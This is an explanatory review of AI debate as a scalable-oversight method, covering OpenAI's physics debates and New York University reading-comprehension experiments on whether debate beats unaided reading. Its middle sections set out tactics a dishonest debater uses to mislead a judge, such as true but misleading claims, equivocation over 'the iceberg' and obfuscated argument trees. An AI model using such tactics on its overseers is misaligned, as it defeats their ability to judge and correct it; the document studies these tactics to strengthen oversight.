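# Human judges in AI debate experiments: their errors, their pooling, and whether debate beats reading alone

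## What a debate experiment measures and what its judges are compared with

Debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who lacks their knowledge picks one. The OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method in which the judge's verdict is the reward, so the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins verdicts. Whether this would make them honest depends in part on how well people judge. Researchers have tested that by having people judge debates on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

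### The supervision problem and the debate game

A common way to train language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those scores, then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training only teaches a model to sound truthful.

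Irving and colleagues start by sorting tasks by how hard they are for a person to judge. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. In the hardest cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to find, so a second system has to point them out. That system's criticism can also be mistaken and need a critic of its own, and so on. Irving and colleagues propose debate to handle this regress. Two agents see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

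"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point but can weigh each once a debater raises it. Most considerations (beaches, prices, the season) never come up. If both debaters are strong, the line of argument they followed is evidence about those they didn't, since either debater would have chosen a better one from the start.

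The proposal rests on one assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is plainly true in some cases. Suppose a debater misstates how many primes there are among the first million or so whole numbers, which is too many for the judge to count. The opponent asks for a separate count for each half of the range. Since the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and the opponent says which. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about twenty halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

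The general argument has the same shape. Write $H(q,x)=1$ if the judge accepts an answer to question $q$ after reading argument $x$. A lone advocate succeeds whenever some persuasive argument exists:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$$

With an opponent, the argument must survive every possible reply $y$:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Each further turn in the debate adds another quantifier. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can use such a debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, any problem a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes). With a lone advocate, the same judge can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

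### Why the judges need testing

In that proof the judge is an algorithm that never errs on the last step, but people do. Irving and colleagues said that whether their own assumption holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no reply may change the judge's mind. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) restates the difficulty, saying that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

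Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, built a research programme on this point. They argued that whether debate works depends on facts about human reasoning that better machine learning will not supply. They pictured debate as something that amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts, but a judge who welcomes arguments that flatter a prejudice would train debaters to flatter it. This suggests that debate works only if judges are above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell offered the threshold as an intuition and did not claim to know whether people are above it.

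Language models in 2019 could not carry on a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the two debaters and the judge. They also described what makes a question useful. The experimenters must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must have some fact to check. A complete proof should not fit within the word limit, and a speaker's manner or timing should not reveal who is lying.

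In an informal trial at OpenAI, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated whether two complexity classes, PP and BPP, are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and chose the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout, then showed the transcript to several other judges. All of them picked the honest side. Two debates prove little, but the first seems to have failed because of the uncorrected misunderstanding rather than because the lie was hard to refute.

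### One trial, from question to verdict

In a typical trial, the judge sees a question and two answers, one correct and one incorrect. Some experimenters then ask for the judge's prior belief, meaning what the judge thinks before seeing any argument. The honest debater is then assigned the correct answer and the dishonest debater the incorrect one, but the judge does not know which debater is which.

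In the original proposal, neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, because human debaters might otherwise both be inclined to tell the truth. Their other reason was that if honesty beats every liar, it is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play well would adopt it.

The debaters then argue in rounds, and seemingly minor details of how the rounds are run can change the verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both debaters write each round at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges tended to favour whoever speaks second. Michael and colleagues withheld each round's speeches until both were in, because liars often take longer to write, which could give them away.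 Some designs let the judge question the debaters between rounds, while others give the judge a finished transcript. At the end, the judge chooses an answer and gives a probability, such as 80% for answer A.

The main result is judge accuracy, the share of trials in which judges choose correctly. When the debaters' roles are fixed, this is also the honest debater's win rate, so it depends on the debaters as well as the judges. Irving and Askell stressed that experiments need to test whether the *winning* strategy is honest. Debaters picked at random may lie clumsily, in which case high accuracy is weak evidence of how well the same judges would resist a practised liar. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who used language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that judge accuracy on debates by already trained models gives no direct evidence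 about debate as a training method, though they think it sensible to check accuracy before attempting the training.

### A hidden source in place of a superior mind

A debate experiment needs questions whose answers are known, so that verdicts can be scored, but that the judge cannot answer alone. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used an arrangement called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than the people trying to get good answers from it but less capable than a second group who could check those answers. Debate experiments adapt this, mostly by letting the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues described this information asymmetry as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

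The judge still needs some evidence that cannot be false. For example, debating how a coin landed is not useful if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debaters therefore quote short passages from the source, and software marks quotations that match it word for word as genuine.

Hiding a text from the judge only imperfectly reproduces the gap between future AI systems and people. Kenton and colleagues object that these systems will probably surpass people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in access to documents, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own study. Carro and colleagues used no hidden text and had a strong language model debate little-known scientific and technological developments before people with no expertise in them. This gap between debater and judge is closer to the one expected with future systems, but its size is much harder to state.

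The hidden texts usually come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions on long stories and articles. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and write questions with four options each. Five people then answered each question under a time limit. They saw the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer after the text disappeared. Another three or five people read the whole text without a time limit, answered the question, and reported whether it had a single best answer. The official answer was the majority vote of these untimed readers and the writer. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 were kept, and the 3,360 that most of the timed readers got wrong form the hard subset.

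Michael and colleagues narrowed this further, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Both teams kept only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, which the dataset's definition does not require. They used science-fiction stories so that general knowledge would help little, and cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

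### What debate has to beat

Judges' accuracy in debate is meaningful only when compared with their accuracy under another condition. The most common comparison is consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a person who cannot check the facts relies on a single source that may be unreliable, but a consultant assigned the wrong answer is deliberately trying to deceive. Experimenters also equalise the total amount of argument in the two conditions. Khan and colleagues, for example, allowed a consultant 300 words per round and each debater 150.

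Scores in this baseline depend heavily on the even split between honest and dishonest consultants. A judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50%. A judge who believes 90% of the honest ones and rejects 60% of the dishonest ones scores 75%, the average of the two. If an ordinary assistant were right nine times in ten, a user who always believed it would score 90%. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline, and they added a version, open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own side.

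The other comparisons take away or add something else.

| Comparison | What the judge has to go on | What a difference from debate isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing; 50% with two answers | Whether the verdicts carry any information |
| Naive baseline | The question and the answers | What the arguments and quotations add to a guess |
| Timed reading | The source for a minute or so | Whether arguments are worth more than one's own hurried search |
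| Consultancy | One expert, wrong half the time | What an opponent adds |
| Full reading | The whole source, no time limit | How much of the debaters' knowledge fails to reach the judge |

The naive baseline can be above chance because the wording of the options gives hints. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people reached 60% accuracy that way. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's belief before the debate instead of using a separate naive group, which also shows who changed their mind and in which direction.

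Timed reading and full reading are both forms of unaided reading, in which the judge answers from the source without any debater. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses timed reading as its comparison. Accuracy under timed reading is not always lower than under consultancy, though the order of the table might suggest it, because a judge with a minute to read the text and a judge with an expert who may be lying have different handicaps. The original hurried readers of QuALITY cannot serve as the baseline, because at least three of the five got each hard question wrong. Their accuracy on that subset therefore cannot exceed 40%, and some of their errors were bad luck that a new group of hurried readers would not repeat.

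The usual figure for the accuracy of people who read the full text is 89%. Pang and colleagues got it by giving a sample of 20 texts to new readers and taking the majority vote of three readers on each four-option question, so it is hard to compare with the accuracy of a single judge choosing between two options. Khan and colleagues treat it as a lower bound for their own questions, which they filtered more strictly.

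### Calibration

Because judges give probabilities, experimenters can also measure calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. When well-calibrated judges are 80% confident, they are right about 80% of the time. Calibration is useful because it lets people who use the verdicts set aside the doubtful ones.

The standard measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

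$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Michael and colleagues used bins ten percentage points wide. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts at 95% confidence and ten at 65%. Eight of the first ten are right, so the judge is overconfident by 15 points in that bin. Seven of the second ten are right, so the judge is underconfident there by 5 points. The error is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.10.

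A judge can have a low calibration error without judging well. Someone who answers "50%" every time and is right half the time has an error of zero but gives the experimenters no information about which answer is correct, so accuracy should be reported too. Small samples inflate the error. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives ten verdicts at 75%, the share that are correct cannot be exactly 75%, and it has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points from chance alone.

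## OpenAI's debates over physics problems

Irving and Askell's plan, with people as both debaters and the judge, became a project at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates in which people who understood a physics puzzle argued over it before a judge who did not. The team looked for ways debate could fail, and whenever they found one, they rewrote the rules and tried again. Most later studies aimed instead to measure judges' accuracy.

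### Questions, debaters and judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought about concepts but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens, but nobody on the project could easily explain why.

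At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but worried that these workers rush. They switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably, so careless judging was not the only problem. The team then gave up statistical comparisons with baselines and set a fixed target instead. Judges should find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

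The researchers later recruited judges through another online service, Positly, but again got poor judgements, so they added a screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected judges who were attentive but not physics experts.

### Evasion, and rules to stop it

In the free-text debates, a dishonest debater could avoid the point. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. The judge then had to remember which questions were still open as more were added, and often saw the two debaters restate their best points.

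The team therefore imposed a structure similar to the repeated halving in the prime-counting example. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims, 250 characters in all, and objects to the other's claims. The debater who made a claim either concedes the objection or contests it. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge rules mainly on one narrow claim and assumes that exactly one debater is honest, so catching either debater in a lie is enough to decide the debate.

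Dishonest debaters had ways around this too. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists several, along with the rule that countered each.

| Problem | Why it defeats the judge | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are all true but mislead together | Each round takes up a single claim, and that claim is true | Debaters can also contest whether the claims support the answer |
| Steering back to the same question again and again | The debate never reaches a claim the judge can settle | Choosing the next topic costs a debater a little of their score |
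| Stating 99.99% confidence where 98% is right | The inflated figure looks better 98 times in 100 | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, so a rare miss is expensive |

Deducting points for choosing a topic relies on the debaters knowing more than the judge. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is loses points a few times before reaching it and then wins them back, while a dishonest debater facing a correct argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

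### An iceberg with two meanings

Narrow rounds made another tactic easier. Suppose an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. When the air escapes, the water level does not change, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The dishonest debater argues that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice does take up more room below the waterline than it did, but only as much as the ice and air took up together before.

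The argument depends on two senses of "the iceberg", the ice alone and the ice together with the air. If the honest debater contests the claim that displacement increases, the opponent replies that the term meant the ice alone, and the judge sees an attack on a true statement. If the honest debater contests the step from displacement to spilling, the opponent replies that the term meant the ice and air together, which makes that step sound. The judge decides one of these rounds and has little reason to notice that the term meant something else in the other.

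The honest debater can try to point out the switch, but has only 250 characters to explain it to a judge who is new to the concept. Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. The judge also cannot simply rule against whoever is vague, because honest debaters are vague too when they have so little space.

### Cross-examination

The remedy is to fix what a statement means by asking its author straight after they wrote it, before they know which part the opponent will attack. Between AI debaters, it would go like this:

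1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later the opponent asks the copy a question of up to 200 characters. Here it would be whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and air below the waterline or the ice only.
3. The copy answers without knowing where the debate went next, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. The opponent may repeat the question, perhaps ten times.
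4. If the usual answer is "the ice only", the honest debater contests the step to spilling. If it is "ice and air", they contest the claim that the iceberg sinks, because the air does not sink but escapes. If the answers conflict, they show the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination happens outside the debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes. Evasive answers are also worth quoting. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination greatly expands the problems a judge can settle, from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

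People can only approximate this, since nobody can save a copy of a person. One substitute lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer go back to the disputed statement and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. Another gives each debater a teammate, who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers in the debater's place. But the teammate may interpret an honest sentence differently from the debater. Human opponents also cannot predict each other's answers, whereas an honest model debating a copy of itself could, because both would have the same knowledge.

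Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, but they gave no figures comparing accuracy with and without it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked for an experiment that would make this comparison. AISI notes in *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research problems, that later human experiments, such as the New York University debates, did not use cross-examination.

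### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination can hold a debater to an argument, but the opponent still has to find the flaw in it. Barnes could not find the flaw in one case, while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Her honest side argued that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine.

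The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one of the pipes had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water further. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she could not identify the faulty step. Any correct argument for unequal jets would have to involve friction or some other loss of energy, and Bernoulli's principle assumes there is none.

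In such a debate, the dishonest debater presents a series of plausible steps, and the honest debater insists that there is a mistake somewhere. The honest debater can also use the perpetual-motion argument, which a judge might find simpler. But the judge then has to weigh two whole arguments in a field they do not understand, which the structured rounds were supposed to prevent.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument: both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, a few faulty steps are enough to make it so, and neither debater knows which steps they are. The pipe argument was short. A dishonest debater can build much longer ones on purpose, without knowing where the error ends up. To defend a false claim $F$, choose some statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

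$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \Rightarrow F$$

Exactly one of them is false. If $A$ is true, the implication is false, and if $A$ is false, the first assertion is false. Splitting both in the same way gives four claims, one of them false, and ten rounds of splitting give 1,024. An honest debater who has to guess which half to contest each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

The judge cannot solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for their physics questions, each tree had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain an error somewhere. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, one debater calls an error unlikely, the other calls it likely, and the step that the judge inspects is almost certainly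 fine.

Making the debaters write out everything would help only with short arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI system can become too long for it to write out if a person must be able to judge every step. Barnes and Christiano see the same gap in human experts, who can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to give, in reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. For example, a physicist may have learned from many problems that reasoning about energy is less error-prone than adding up forces, but the judge has no way to check this.

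### What a handful of debates can establish

Barnes and Christiano believed that they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied, but the evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan (2021) that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. She said they had written some of these arguments and "eyeballed" them. She was pessimistic herself, but did not think other people were obliged to be convinced. A reader of the post who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that this had not been done systematically.

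The two-pipes problem is a counterexample to the claim that an honest debater who knows an answer is wrong can always show where. The iceberg problem shows that a debater can exploit an ambiguous phrase under the rules then in force. But we can't tell from these trials how often either happens, because the team picked puzzles on which debate ought to work but didn't, and kept changing the rules. They also didn't measure how often lay judges side with an obfuscated argument. Barnes thought people could become good at producing such arguments with practice. She also suspected that she would find some of them fishy in mechanics, where she has a feel for what a sensible argument looks like, but would have no such feel in quantum physics. Most lay judges lack that feel in any subject they are asked to judge.

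The New York University debates are the main evidence on the other side. Michael and colleagues traced much of the judges' error to honest debaters who missed evidence and judges who stopped too soon, and they expect practice to reduce both. If that is right, flaws that could not be located were not the main obstacle there. But their debaters were arguing about a story and could often answer a false claim with a verified quotation. A physics puzzle has no such passage to quote, so the result offers limited reassurance about technical questions where the dispute is over the reasoning.

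### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with a protocol in which nobody has to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. The estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims are used to check the earlier one. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover is rewarded only for correctly naming the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward is proportional to the size of that error.

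Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator always exists and needs computing power comparable to the prover's, as long as the number of subclaims per round stays small.

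An honest prover must in return have a stable argument, one that small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn. Formally, if each subclaim has at most probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then for some modest number $\rho$

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The claim that most studies of a drug find it effective has $\rho = 4$ if two-thirds of them do, because a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A proof that needs all ten of its steps to hold has $\rho = 10$, because one wrong step breaks it. In training, the number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows roughly as $\rho$ to the power of the number of rounds. With four rounds, that is on the order of 256 debates for the drug claim and 10,000 for the proof, and the second figure is no better than contesting subclaims at random.

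The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether true or false, because it cannot distinguish between them. This is safe, but it leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Many of the honest physics arguments were long chains in which one error could ruin the whole, so they would lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical steps and their protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Their guarantee concerns average rewards, so an individual verdict can still be wrong, and they leave open what to do when the human judgements at the end err systematically. An early version of the main theorem contained a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of the team later found and fixed.

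In August 2025 AISI described the protocol as empirically untested and called for trials with human participants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed practical experiments as an open question in their July 2026 revision, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) discusses the protocol only as a theoretical result. The proof is little help in setting up a trial, because nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct the estimator, which requires the true answers. People acting as the estimator would have to find good probabilities some other way.

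## One- and two-turn debates against 90 seconds of reading

Unlike the OpenAI team, Parrish and colleagues (mostly at New York University) compared judges' accuracy with and without debaters' arguments. One experiment in 2022 used a single round of arguments, and another later that year added rebuttals. The arguments did not make judges more accurate in either experiment.

Judges in both experiments could open the source text whether or not they also saw arguments, so these experiments are the most direct test of debate against unaided reading. If experimenters hide the text, judges learn something new from almost any genuine quotation, so a debate can raise accuracy even if a minute with the text would have raised it more. Judges who have the text can ignore the debaters and look for the answer themselves, and reading arguments leaves them less time to do so. The drawback of giving judges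 the text is that they can find some of the evidence on their own, so the debaters have only a small advantage.

### A single round of arguments

The questions came from a draft of QuALITY, and each offered only the correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers through the freelancing site Upwork, choosing them from 112 applicants after a paid trial. A writer read the whole story and argued for one assigned answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. Nobody told the writers which answers were correct, but they could usually work it out from the story.

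Writers earned $18 per story. Each time a judge chose an answer they had argued for, they also got 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, because a convincing case for a wrong answer is harder to write. With bonuses, they averaged about $21 an hour. The two sides wrote independently, so neither argument responded to the other.

One question asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The correct answer is that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer assigned the wrong answer quoted lines showing that Pond would have preferred something more tangible than a watch and that he chose to retire on a small income. From these, the writer concluded that prestige meant nothing to him. The quotations are genuine and the interpretation is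 not absurd, so a judge could easily accept it.

The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk. Of 400 who took a short reading test, 249 scored above 90%, and 194 of those went on to judge. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, or roughly $16 an hour for someone who was right 65% of the time. After every question they learned whether they had been right, and with practice their accuracy rose by about four percentage points in every condition. About one task in ten tested their attention, for example by pairing a wrong answer with an argument or quotations from a different question. The median worker got 89% of these right.

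Judges could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the story and, depending on the condition, with further material:

- **Passage alone:** the story and nothing else.
- **Passage and quotations:** the story and both writers' quotations. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the story.
- **Passage, quotations and arguments:** all of this and the two arguments.

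When the time ran out, everything disappeared and the judge had 30 seconds to answer. Workers rotated through the conditions but never judged the same question twice. Three workers judged each question in each condition.

The table gives their accuracy in percent. Parrish and colleagues reported it separately for questions whose wrong answer had tempted QuALITY's original readers who skimmed the story, those who read it in full, or both groups. About half the questions are in the first row.

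| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage alone | Passage and quotations | Passage, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Skimmers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Full readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Judges who saw quotations and arguments were between 1 and 5 points more accurate than those with the passage alone, but judges who saw only the quotations did better still. Weighting the rows gives overall accuracies of 65–69% for the passage alone, about 73% with quotations, and 70–71% with both quotations and arguments. So the debaters' choice of what to quote helped the judges, but their arguments added nothing to it.

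Parrish and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. Their released dataset covers 1,472 questions, and three verdicts on each would make about 4,400 per condition. If these verdicts were independent, the 95% margin on a difference between two conditions would be about two points either way. This is only a rough guide, because each worker judged many questions and the verdicts are therefore not quite independent. The two or three points that judges lost when they saw arguments could be partly chance, but these figures make a large benefit from the arguments unlikely.

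### Adding rebuttals

One objection to the one-turn experiment is that it was hardly a debate, since the writers didn't reply to each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore kept the original arguments and hired writers to rebut them. The paper gives the number of writers as 10 in one place and 12 in another. Each writer attacked one argument per question and could add new quotations. The pay was again $18 per story, plus a bonus for each judge who chose the writer's side, which was 20 cents if that side was correct and 75 cents if it was incorrect. Between two rounds of writing, they saw which of their rebuttals had worked.

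In one story, an alien ship has captured some people, and judges must decide what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer differs only in saying that the masters are bounty hunters. In the rebuttals, the honest debater points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quotes a line in which the masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The dishonest debater calls the honest argument deceptive for leaving out the masters' hostile intentions. Quotations can't prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge who has the text can search it for them.

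This time the judges were freelancers. The researchers picked 32 from 144 applicants based on short writing samples and relevant experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After a pilot, they kept the 16 who had performed best. These judges had typically spent about two minutes in the pilot on the verdict they gave with the passage open, so the main experiment allowed five minutes per verdict, rather than the 90 seconds used in the earlier study.

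Judges answered after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, using a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. In the comparison condition, they saw the quotations from each stage without the arguments. The study had no condition with the passage alone, so it tests what arguments add to reading with quotations as a guide, but not how either compares with unaided reading.

Bonuses ranged from a gain of 60 cents for a fully confident correct answer to a loss of 60 cents for a fully confident wrong one. At first, judges who were less than 60% sure could expect to earn the most by abstaining. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and several said in a survey that they disliked appearing indecisive. The researchers then raised that threshold to 75%. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were right, wrong or abstentions.

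| Bonus scheme and stage | Passage and quotations | Passage, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60%, opening arguments | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0 | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8 |
| Abstain below 60%, after rebuttals | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7 | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1 |
| Abstain below 75%, opening arguments | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0 | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1 |
| Abstain below 75%, after rebuttals | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6 | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0 |

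Excluding abstentions, judges under the first bonus scheme were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. They were also confidently wrong more often when they had read arguments. Under the second scheme, judges were right 82–83% of the time with or without arguments. Parrish and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the arguments, the rebuttals or the bonus scheme on this measure.

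Most of the gain in the last two rows probably came from the extra quotations or from having a second look, rather than from the rebuttals. Judges who read rebuttals went from 60.6% to 64.7% correct, but judges who saw only quotations improved almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%.

This experiment is much weaker evidence than the first because it had few judges. The reported statistics imply that the main analysis included only 13 of the 16, and the researchers gave neither confidence intervals nor the total number of verdicts. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm from rebuttals.

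### Why the arguments did not help

One possible reason is that arguments for wrong answers were as convincing as arguments for right ones. In the second study, four of the researchers graded all the arguments about four randomly chosen stories from 1 to 10, with two graders per story. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones, and rebuttals averaged 7.9 and 7.1 respectively. But the graders compared each argument with the best possible one for the same side. Even a hopeless case would score highly if argued well enough, so the grades are mainly evidence that the writers tried hard.

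The judges' choices are better evidence. In the first study, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose that side, and every extra quotation added about 4 points. Arguments for wrong answers were as long as arguments for right ones, so longer arguments swayed judges without making them more accurate. Some judges in the second study also said they picked whichever side gave more detail.

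The type of question may also matter. On questions with a clear factual answer, the graders saw honest writers point to the decisive passage, while their opponents took facts out of context or lied. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers could be defensible. Parrish and colleagues suspect that these questions make reading comprehension especially hard for debate. If so, arguments should help more on the factual questions, but the researchers did not publish separate accuracy figures for the two types.

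Lack of time probably isn't the main reason the arguments didn't help. Some pilot judges in the first study complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers also tried limits of 90 and 120 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed, and the small improvement was largest among judges who had only the passage. In the second study, judges had five minutes per verdict, and the arguments still weren't useful.

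In the main part of the first study, the median judge took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 seconds without them. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so judges must have skimmed or skipped them, or read them instead of the story. Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 of these workers about their strategies. 51 said they used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after being misled, and the other 19 gave answers that fit neither group. Workers who reported reading the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but whether they reported reading the arguments made no significant difference.

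This supports the explanation that judges already got most of what the arguments could tell them by skimming the story with the quotations as a guide. Judges still had much to learn, since people who read the full text do far better than 73% on these questions. The arguments may have failed to help because a judge can check a quotation against the story in seconds, while checking an interpretation of it takes much longer. A judge who has been fooled a few times then has good reason to rely on the quotations alone.

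Another explanation is that no debater had to defend a claim for long. The rebuttals partly tested this, and 90% of those for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly addressed the argument they attacked. But the writers of the opening arguments had not expected a reply, so they had no reason to avoid claims that an opponent could expose. No one answered the rebuttals either. Michael and colleagues think the possibility of another round matters because it makes lying riskier for a debater.

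There is a little evidence that the length of a debate doesn't matter much. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a model judging debates between trained models was about equally accurate after one turn and after two. But two turns are still few, and a model may judge differently from a person, so the result is weak evidence about people judging a debate that continues until they are satisfied.

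Finally, judges could not question the writers. A judge unsure what counted as humility in the story about Si Pond could not ask either side why the other's example failed. Neither study varied this, so they provide no direct evidence of how much it mattered. Letting judges ask questions is probably not enough on its own, since it did not make OpenAI's physics debates reliable.

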